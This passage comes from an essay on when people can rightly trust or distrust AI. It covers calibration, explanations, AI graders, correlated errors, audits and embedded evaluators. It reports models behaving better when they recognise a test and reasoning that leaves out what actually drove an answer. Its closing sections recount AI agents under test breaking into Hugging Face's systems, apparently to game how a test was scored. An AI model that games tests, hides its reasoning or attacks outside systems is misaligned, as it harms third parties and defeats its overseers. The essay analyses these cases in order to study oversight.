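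Yet the estimates put the problems in roughly the right order, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more and only 5 of the other 70. A mathematician would have done well to start with the highest-rated problems and ignore the percentages. The model made these forecasts before attempting the problems, which is harder than judging a finished answer, and nine successes are too few to measure the quality of the ranking precisely. The mathematician also couldn't have learned from the percentages alone that they were too high but roughly in order. Khaitan and colleagues learned this by having the model attempt the problems and checking its proofs.

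Models may contain better information about their accuracy than they state. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models (2026)* reports that a pattern in models' internal activity tracks whether their answers are correct, but is almost unrelated to the pattern that governs the confidence they state. Adjusting the confidence pattern to match the accuracy pattern made stated confidence much better calibrated. Developers can make this adjustment, but users see only the stated figure and have to trust that developers have made it.

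### Can people use what a model reveals about its uncertainty?

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' internal confidence with people's confidence in the models' answers. In the first of two experiments, 122 participants read explanations written by three models, all now old, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78. The participants' estimates had an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60, a little better than guessing, and on the multiple-choice questions they overestimated the models' accuracy.

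In the second experiment, the explanations varied in length and began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". Participants were less confident when the wording expressed doubt. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at spotting mistakes. When the researchers selected only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so people can learn something from honest expressions of doubt.

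But this did not help them answer the multiple-choice questions. Most participants knew little about the subjects, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. Participants who knew that an answer was doubtful still had only their own knowledge to find a better one.

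*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations (2026)* cites an earlier finding that confidence scores brought people's trust closer to a system's accuracy but didn't improve their decisions, because people couldn't tell right outputs from wrong ones at the same level of confidence. More detail about a model's uncertainty may not help much either. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal (2026)* compared displays that showed uncertainty about small pieces of text, about relations between things, or about the whole output. Participants' average confidence in the model's answers was between 3.4 and 3.6 on a five-point scale for every display.

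Stated confidence is therefore most useful to someone who can act on it in another way. For example, a hospital could send the pneumonia program's least confident reports to a second radiologist. The hospital would still have to check some of the high-confidence reports to find mistakes in them.

### Do explanations reveal mistakes?

An explanation can give people a reason to accept or reject an output. Peters and Visser point out that research on explainable AI has mostly emphasised reasons for accepting outputs. One example they discuss is the work of Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin, who in 2016 published a popular method for explaining a model's predictions.

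Ribeiro and his co-authors deliberately trained a bad program to distinguish wolves from huskies. It called an animal a wolf if there was snow in the picture. They showed its predictions, including two mistakes, to 27 students who had studied machine learning, and 10 of them trusted it. The researchers then showed the students which parts of each picture had led to the prediction. Those parts were snow, and only 3 students still trusted the program.

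This explanation worked because the students could judge it without relying on the program. They knew that snow does not make a dog a wolf. The physician could use an explanation of the pneumonia program in the same way. If the program highlights a hospital stamp in the corner of an X-ray, she has a strong reason to distrust the report. If it highlights part of the lung, she learns much less, because the program could be using the right part of the image and still misread it.

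A chatbot's explanation is different because it is more generated text, which may not describe how the chatbot reached its answer. According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, people who saw such explanations on their own rated unfaithful ones just as trustworthy as genuine ones. A patient who reads plausible reasons for a diagnosis may feel she has checked it, although the reasons come from the same source as the diagnosis.

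Explanations do not reliably raise trust either. Visser and colleagues describe the evidence on this effect as mixed or inconclusive. Mixed results would be good news if explanations lowered trust mainly in wrong outputs, but a study that measures only average trust cannot show whether they did. Researchers would also have to compare how often people accept right and wrong outputs with and without an explanation.

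### AI systems as graders

Companies and researchers now often use one language model to grade another's answers, because people are too slow and expensive to grade them all. This can work well. Steyvers and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether short answers to trivia questions matched reference answers, and it agreed with human graders on 97% of the questions they compared. But people had already supplied the reference answers, so the model only had to recognise when two phrases meant the same thing.

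Without reference answers, an AI grader must rely on its own ability to answer the question, and it may give higher scores to answers that resemble what it would have written. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported in 2024 that language models tended to rate their own texts above those of other models and people, even when human judges considered the texts equally good.

When a strong model prefers its own answers, those answers may really be better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues separated justified preference from bias by using mathematics, factual questions and computer code, where they could establish which answers were correct. They found that much of the preference in capable models was legitimate, and that models that were better at a task were also better at judging it. But when strong models did get an answer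 wrong, they were especially likely to prefer it to a correct one. Having the grader write out its reasoning first reduced this harmful bias.

This is a serious weakness in a tool for finding mistakes, because a grader that is good on average may be worst on the answers its user most needs it to reject. Using a different model as the grader helps only partly. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that graders also favoured other models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that models' mistakes became more similar as the models improved.

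### What agreement is worth when systems share mistakes

If two AI systems are each wrong on 10% of yes/no questions and their errors are independent, they will both be right on 81% of the questions and both be wrong on 1%. When they agree, they are therefore wrong about 1.2% of the time (0.01/0.82).

Now suppose the second system errs in 60% of the cases where the first does. Both are then wrong 6% of the time. The second must also be wrong in another 4% of cases to reach its 10% error rate, which leaves 86% in which both are right. They agree on 92% of questions, and the shared answer is wrong about 6.5% of the time (0.06/0.92). The general formula is

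chance that the shared answer is wrong = eq / (1 − 2e(1 − q))

where e is the error rate of each system, and q is the chance that the second is wrong when the first is.

| How often the second system is wrong when the first is | How often they disagree | Chance that a shared answer is wrong | Share of the first system's mistakes that disagreement reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 18% | 1.2% | 90% |
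| 30% | 14% | 3.5% | 70% |
| 60% | 8% | 6.5% | 40% |
| 100% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

Two systems that share many errors disagree less often, but their disagreement is still an equally good ground for distrust. In each of the first three rows, the first system is wrong in half of the cases where the two disagree, compared with a tenth of cases overall. A user who checks every disagreement will rarely waste her time, but she may badly overestimate how reliable the answers are when the systems agree.

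AI systems from different companies share errors. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models choosing at random from three or more wrong options would match at most a third of the time. The 60% in the calculation is a different measure, of how often the second system is wrong at all. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them.

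To find out how far two systems share errors, somebody has to compare their answers with correct ones and count how often both are wrong. A second AI therefore provides much better grounds for distrust to someone who has access to such a comparison than to someone who only has two chatbots open.

### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's second one

Computer scientists have faced a similar problem with ordinary software. Compilers are programs that turn source code people can read into instructions a machine can run. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a compiler that secretly adds a back door whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords. Anyone reading the compiler's source code could find this trick, so Thompson added a second one, which inserted both tricks whenever the compiler compiled a new copy of itself.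 He could then delete both from the source code, and every later copy of the compiler would still contain them.

Someone who reads the source code of the password program and the compiler will find nothing wrong with either. If she recompiles everything to be safe, she uses the corrupted compiler to do it. Thompson concluded that people can't trust code they did not totally create themselves.

David A. Wheeler answered Thompson with a test called diverse double-compiling, which he described in a 2005 paper and a 2009 doctoral dissertation. The tester first compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler. She then uses the resulting program to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with and always turns the same source code into the same instructions, the result should match the suspect compiler bit for bit. If the suspect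 compiler contains Thompson's tricks and the second compiler does not, the result will differ from the suspect compiler.

The second compiler only has to be free of any trick that affects this test, and an attacker would find it much harder to corrupt two unrelated compilers in the same way than to corrupt one. Wheeler's method therefore reduces what the tester has to trust, but a match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source code. She still has to read that code and trust the machine that makes the comparison.

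The method has no exact equivalent for language models. Two good models trained separately won't match bit for bit, and nobody can work out a model's behaviour by reading its training program the way a programmer reads source code. The closest equivalent is in mathematics, where a very different kind of software can check an AI's work. Khaitan and colleagues had every accepted proof translated into Lean, a language in which a small program checks each step. Unlike a language model, this program is not prone to accepting an argument because it is plausible.

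Lean reduces what people must take on trust, but does not eliminate it. It can establish that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, but not that the statement means what mathematicians meant. Lean's library also lacked some of the geometry involved, so several proofs take geometric facts as assumptions. To check the translations, the researchers had one model turn the formal statements back into English and another compare the result with the original problem. This exposed errors in two earlier drafts. But the files that passed include two solutions that worked only because the written questions omitted conditions. In one, setting a quantity to zero made the equation trivial. Both solutions were correct but did not answer what mathematicians wanted to know, so Khaitan and colleagues excluded them from the nine successes.

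### When tests and visible reasoning mislead

The checks described so far are reliable only if a system's behaviour in tests is representative of its behaviour elsewhere. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported a reason to doubt this. After they trained models not to break rules covertly, covert rule-breaking became much rarer in their tests, but the models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they were being tested. The researchers found evidence that recognising a test itself reduced the misbehaviour, so they could not attribute all of the improvement to better behaviour in general.

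Passing a test is weaker evidence that a system is trustworthy if it would have passed whether or not it was trustworthy. Titelbaum makes this point with the king and the jester, though his case is more extreme, since models do still fail such tests. A failed test remains nearly as informative. If a system breaks rules even when its reasoning describes the situation as a test, people have a good reason to distrust it, unless the test was so artificial that it has no bearing on ordinary use.

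Some models also display reasoning before they answer, which seems to offer a more direct way to judge them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how complete this reasoning is. They added a hint to a question and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. The written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases for one model and 39% for another. Newer models may do better or worse. In *Safety overview: GPT‑6 Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI reported reduced monitorability, meaning that observers are less able to detect problems from the visible parts of the model's work.

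Visible reasoning can still give strong grounds for distrust. If the reasoning behind a diagnosis mixes up two patients, the physician can reject the diagnosis at once. Reasoning that looks sound gives her weaker grounds for accepting it, because it may leave out whatever determined the answer.

### When the sources are AI-written too

A lawyer who doubts a chatbot's case citations can look them up in a legal database, and a patient can search for her symptoms on a website. These checks work because the database and the website don't depend on the chatbot, but people increasingly use AI to write the sources that others check against. Creston Brooks, Samuel Eggert and Denis Peskoff estimated in 2024 that more than 5% of new English Wikipedia articles contained substantial AI-generated text. They used detection software set to flag only about 1% of articles from before ChatGPT, so their estimate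 depends on trusting software to identify AI-generated text.

In 2025, a Georgia appeals court overturned a divorce-related order because the order relied on cases that did not exist. A lawyer had drafted the order for the trial judge, and the appeals court suspected that AI had invented the cases. If nobody had appealed, a later reader could have found the cases cited in a genuine court order and taken this as evidence that they were real.

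An error can also pass back and forth between people and machines. In 2025, Aaron Snoswell and colleagues traced the history of "vegetative electron microscopy", a phrase that describes no real technique. It apparently began when someone digitised a 1950s journal and words from two neighbouring columns ran together. A translation mistake probably put it into later papers, and several language models then learned to produce it. By 2025 it appeared in about twenty papers. A student who asked a chatbot about the technique and then looked it up could have found published research that seemed to confirm the answer.

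A reader may not know that two of her sources are linked in this way. She sees a chatbot's answer and an article under a person's name, and the article may not show whether its author tested the claim or copied it from a chatbot.

Some sources are still easier to separate from AI output. A textbook printed in 2015 can't have copied a mistake from a chatbot, although the two may share a mistake if the chatbot was trained on the textbook. Photographs of an original document, a call to the laboratory or a new measurement can also help, because they check a claim against something other than circulating text. People still have to trust each of these sources, and old textbooks are of little use for new treatments.

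Hospitals could lose this kind of separate source without noticing. The physician learned from follow-up records which of her earlier patients had clots. If software now drafts those records from the pneumonia program's reports, and busy doctors sign them without changes, a later comparison will show that the reports and records agree closely. Like Roxanne without a dipstick, the hospital would have a perfect record but no independent check on it. To avoid this, it could mark in each record whether the diagnosis came from the program or from a later scan or blood culture, and test the program only against diagnoses from scans and cultures.

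## Can institutions supply the trust that individuals need?

A patient can't make her hospital keep independent records of its diagnoses, and she would probably never learn whether it did. She has no access to most of the grounds that radiologists, engineers and statisticians have for distrusting a program. Somebody else has to gather them and pass them on in a form she can use. Regulators, auditors and outside evaluators offer to do this, but then she has to trust these institutions.

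Paaßen and colleagues concede that healthy distrust is "a limited option" for dealing with the problems of AI. Few people have the time or training to study a system, and companies keep much of the relevant information secret. Even people who know a lot about technology have little idea how an ordinary smartphone works inside. People who do find good reasons for distrust often can't act on them. Companies sell many AI applications as fixed products with strict rules about use and repair, so a user who distrusts one can often only stop using it or accept it as it is. An employee or a welfare applicant may not even have that choice. Paaßen and colleagues conclude that institutions and regulators have to do more, and warn that expecting people to develop healthy distrust can overburden them.

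### Who has a decision to make?

Luhmann distinguishes risk, which people take by their own decisions, from danger, which comes from outside. Some people who are subject to AI have nothing to decide, so they face danger rather than risk. Taking a risk requires both knowledge and control, which Paaßen and colleagues illustrate with a sixteenth-century sailor crossing the Atlantic. If he knows about the pirates and chooses to sail, he takes the risk of capture. A sailor who has never heard of pirates does not take that risk, and neither does an enslaved man forced to sail, though pirates might capture them too.

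The same accident can be a risk for some people and a danger for others. A government that runs a nuclear power station takes a risk, while people across the border face a danger. When a hospital buys a program to read X-rays, the hospital takes a risk and its patients face a danger. Since Luhmann tied trust to risk, people who face a danger can at most have what he called confidence (*Zuversicht*), the hope that things will turn out well. A hospital that urges its patients to trust the program is therefore asking them to take an attitude towards a decision it has already made for them. Patients can still criticise the hospital. Paaßen and colleagues give a similar example, in which a student can question the quality of education at a university where everyone reads and writes with AI.

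In practice, people often have some control. The patient did not choose the program, but she may be able to ask for a radiologist, go to another hospital or complain. Each option turns part of the danger into a risk, because what happens next depends partly on her. So institutions can help by giving people decisions to make. European data protection law, for example, lets people contest some fully automated decisions.

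New choices can also be a burden. Paaßen and colleagues point out that once doctors can offer prenatal testing, expectant parents must decide whether to accept, and ignoring the offer amounts to refusing. A hospital that lets patients opt out of the program likewise gives them a choice, which is worth much more to those with grounds for refusing. A patient who does nothing has in effect accepted the program, and the hospital could then hold her partly responsible for a choice she had no means of making well.

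### Helping people to trust intelligently

The philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks public debate pays too much attention to how much people trust and too little to whether they trust the right people. In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, she cites a British poll in which 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said the same of journalists. These figures don't help a patient decide whether to believe the doctor in front of her. In the Holberg Prize interview *What ought we do?*, O'Neill says the aim is to trust the trustworthy and mistrust the untrustworthy.

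People also act differently from what they tell pollsters. In the BBC Reith Lecture *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, O'Neill (2002) observes that people who say they distrust the water company usually drink its water, while those who really distrust it boil the water or buy bottled water. But when people have no choice, their actions are poor evidence of trust or mistrust. So an AI company can't show that people trust its product by counting users whose employers require them to use it.

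O'Neill doubts that more disclosure would help. Publishing more information can overwhelm people with material they can't assess, and it can make officials evasive because they know everyone will read what they write. She gives the example of medical consent forms, which patients often sign without being able to understand them. The signed form protects the doctor from liability but doesn't help the patient judge the treatment. She thinks the main threat to trust is deception, not secrecy. To place trust well, people need to be able to trace a particular claim to its source and check it, ideally by asking questions.

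Part of her case is weak. She argues that something must be wrong with modern methods of accountability because reported trust declined as they spread. But many other things changed in those decades, and she also argues that polls are poor evidence that people trust less than they used to. Her point about usable evidence doesn't depend on the polls, and it applies to the safety reports that AI developers now publish. These can run to more than a hundred pages, and most customers couldn't tell a thorough one from a poor one.

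O'Neill would rather have professionals and institutions explain their work to independent people who have the time and experience to judge it and report on it. She says this reporting should give institutions a reason to behave well and give non-experts evidence they can understand. It doesn't end the trust regress, and she doesn't claim it does. She says that "trust is needed precisely because all guarantees are incomplete," and she sees no complete answer to the old question of who will guard the guardians.

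### Institutions that deserve distrust

An institution may itself be distrustworthy, which De Proost and Pozzi define as giving people good reason to distrust it. They adapt Hawley's commitment-based account of distrust to explain how this happens. Hawley assumed that people don't rely on those they distrust, but De Proost and Pozzi object that they often have to. Many people lack the power to avoid those they distrust. A Black patient in the United States, for example, may expect worse treatment because of her race and still need a doctor when she is ill.

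De Proost and Pozzi also think that someone can distrust an institution that has made no commitment, if it ought to have made one. For example, a group of patients can distrust a hospital that shows no concern for treating them properly, even if it never promised to.

De Proost and Pozzi apply these ideas to NarxCare, a system that US doctors use to estimate a patient's risk of misusing opioids. Doctors often give its score more weight than the patient's account of her pain. A patient with a high score has no effective way to clear her record or learn what produced the score. De Proost and Pozzi call this institutional opacity, a term they take from Havi Carel and Ian James Kidd. Bureaucracy, jargon and unclear responsibilities already make hospitals hard to understand, and an opaque program adds to the confusion, most of which would remain even if the algorithm were published.

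De Proost and Pozzi's account does not cleanly separate an institution's faults from people's attitudes to it. They treat distrustworthiness as a property of the institution, but the two conditions for it, that people rely on the institution despite distrusting it and that they see no commitment from it, depend partly on what people believe. An excellent hospital with badly misinformed patients could meet both conditions unless the patients must also have good reasons for their views, which they would have to get from somewhere. The account is more useful for deciding who should answer for a bad outcome. A patient can hold the hospital responsible even if nobody can tell which doctor, supplier or program caused the harm. De Proost and Pozzi want hospitals to begin by acknowledging the injustices that gave people reason for distrust, though they add that this alone doesn't entitle a hospital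 to renewed trust.

### Oversight and audits in law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. The article also says they should be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has delayed them, so as of December 2026 nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The new date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, and 2 December 2027 for other high-risk systems.

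Awareness of automation bias probably won't achieve much by itself. In experiments by Peters and Scharlau, telling people to be sceptical did not make them better at rejecting wrong advice. The power to override a system is more useful, provided the overseer can tell when to use it. Article 14 also contains a stronger safeguard for some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features. In most cases, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If they really work separately, one is less likely to repeat the other's mistake.

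The organisation that uses the system will usually pay the overseer and decide how much time and authority she has. A hospital could technically comply with the rule by having a tired doctor approve two hundred reports an hour. National authorities are supposed to check compliance, and patients will have to trust them to do it. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux argues that lawmakers should assume overseers may be incompetent or biased and design oversight accordingly, for instance by having groups make decisions and limiting how long overseers serve.

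Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits of companies that develop the most advanced AI, and California's AB 1405 provides for a public register of AI auditors. When an audit is legally required, the auditor's access no longer depends on the company's consent, which the company could withdraw. But the company may still pay the auditor. Companies usually choose and pay their own financial auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to avoid offending them. O'Neill mentions Enron, the American energy company whose auditors failed to stop a huge accounting fraud.

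A register of auditors makes it easier to check the auditors themselves. The 2025 text of AB 1405 would let people report misconduct by registered auditors, so complaints about the same firm could be collected in one place. But an entry in the register would show only that an auditor had enrolled. To find out whether its audits are any good, somebody would have to repeat some of them or compare their findings with what later went wrong.

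### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring independent evaluators into their companies and give them much the same access as employees. Later that month, executives of six technology companies signed a White House document pledging to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) stresses that these steps are voluntary and that evaluators have much less power than the companies they assess.

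Anthropic's reasons resemble O'Neill's case for expert scrutiny over mass disclosure. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic explains that it can't publish all its safety information because some of it could help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. It therefore lets evaluators study the information and publish their conclusions. It has started giving this access to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally.

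Another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, shows how hard independence is to define. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work, and the two firms have run a joint business group since an agreement in December 2025. Accenture is probably too large to depend on Anthropic, but it still has a reason to keep a valuable partner happy. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

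Nonprofit evaluators with their own funding avoid part of this problem. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But its donors may have interests too, and it still needs the companies' permission to see anything. METR has also disclosed two security incidents of its own. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. The disclosure counts in its favour, but the public has to rely on METR's own account of how serious the incidents were.

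OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms for Apollo are the best documented. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months and investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them. The team will test specific claims, such as that no model has attempted this during OpenAI's internal use, so the evaluation could go badly for OpenAI, a risk that a general description of the company's safety work would not carry.

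OpenAI controls much of the evidence. It will choose which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report. OpenAI can also withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because it is unfavourable. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a further condition that Apollo may publish what it learned from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way.

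If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers can then tell whether Apollo looked and found nothing or was unable to look, though they will still have to guess what the missing evidence contained. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

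Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed the company had dismissed them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but if other employees believe the two, they may tell evaluators less.

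Even an honest evaluator with full access could miss a lot. One security specialist in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* objects that six people can't audit a leading AI company. He says large banks have teams of resident examiners, and that reading what the AI company produces would take up most of a small team's time. The science of testing AI models is also immature. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR that test results may be weak evidence of how a model behaves in other settings.

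Transluce's project is a partial check on the people who test AI models. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to look for deception and similar behaviour in its models. Nobody has an equivalent arrangement for reviewing the evaluators. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) borrows from auditing in other high-stakes industries, and acknowledges that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings.

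### How the public learned of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. On 26 August, OpenAI published its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published their own investigations. METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

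Nobody in this sequence could observe all of it.

| Who | What they could examine themselves | What they had to take from others |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Signs of the attack on its own systems | What the agents had been doing inside OpenAI, and why |
| OpenAI | Its records of the agents | Damage at Hugging Face that those records did not show |
| METR and Redwood | The evidence they could obtain about the agents | That OpenAI's records were complete and genuine |
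| A newspaper reader | The published reports, if she had time to read them | Nearly everything |

There is very strong evidence that the attack happened, because the victim and the company responsible both confirmed it. OpenAI's admission is especially good evidence because admitting that the agents were its own was against its interests. But Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so silence would also have been risky for OpenAI. The case doesn't show that OpenAI would have disclosed an incident that no outsider had noticed.

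The count of 700 agents is less secure, since it depends on OpenAI's records and on how the investigators decided which agents had taken part. The explanation of what the agents were trying to do is weaker still. Tom's Guide describes them as trying to cheat on a test. METR thought their behavior seemed aimed mainly at working out how the test was scored, and less at stealing the answers. Evidence about their aims comes largely from what the agents wrote, and models' written reasoning can leave out what influenced them.

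In August METR was investigating OpenAI's failure, and by November it had agreed to do further work inside the company. That work may make METR's future reports better informed, but OpenAI can decline to renew the arrangement, so readers have reason to check whether METR keeps publishing findings that OpenAI would dislike.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem arose too early in development for outsiders to have caught it by testing a finished model, which was their usual approach until recently. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it wants to do embedded evaluations. But testing a finished model comes too late to prevent an attack that happens during development.

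California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack just one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". This is an allegation, and the state has a reason to present OpenAI's record in the worst light. But lawyers in a civil case can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, which evaluators can't do. If the case goes to trial, OpenAI's lawyers will also have a strong incentive to find mistakes in the state's count.

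### Do institutions only lengthen the chain?

A sceptic could say that these institutions have made the regress worse. A customer who had to trust OpenAI before July now has to trust a journalist's report of what METR said about OpenAI's records, and she may wonder who audits METR. O'Neill accepts that even elaborate measures against betrayal depend on trust in the end.

A claim can become less reliable as more people pass it on. If it passes through four people and each reports it correctly 95% of the time, it reaches the reader intact only about 81% of the time. An auditor who just repeats what the company told him therefore makes the claim slightly less reliable, and he may also make it sound more certain than it is.

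Institutions do better when they give people several routes to the same fact. If two such chains have independent failures, both will fail at once less than 4% of the time. When only one fails, the two accounts will usually conflict, so the reader at least learns that something is wrong. The benefit disappears if the chains make the same mistakes, as it does with AI systems that check each other.

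Sources with opposed interests are less likely to share some mistakes. Hugging Face, OpenAI and the state of California would each gain from a different story. Hugging Face has no reason to repeat an excuse that favours OpenAI, and OpenAI has no reason to accept an exaggerated charge from California. If all three agree about a fact, their agreement is hard to explain by self-interest. A reader can use this reasoning without understanding the technology if she knows roughly what each party wants.

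The reply has limits, because rivals with different interests can still rely on the same incomplete evidence. If OpenAI's software failed to record some of the agents' activity, OpenAI, METR and a court could all reach the same wrong conclusion from those records. Apparent rivals may also share interests. AI companies and the evaluators who work inside them both benefit if the public believes that voluntary evaluation is enough, and METR works with both OpenAI and Anthropic. It therefore matters that some checks come from those who don't need the companies' permission, such as courts, regulators and the victims of an incident.

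Hugging Face was an unusually capable victim because it had its own engineers and records and could announce the attack without asking OpenAI. If a program misses a patient's pneumonia, she has none of these advantages. She may not know that a program read her X-ray, and the hospital and the manufacturer would both prefer to treat her case as an isolated mistake. Unless a regulator, a patients' organisation or a group of researchers collects many such cases, no rival party will have the evidence to contradict them.
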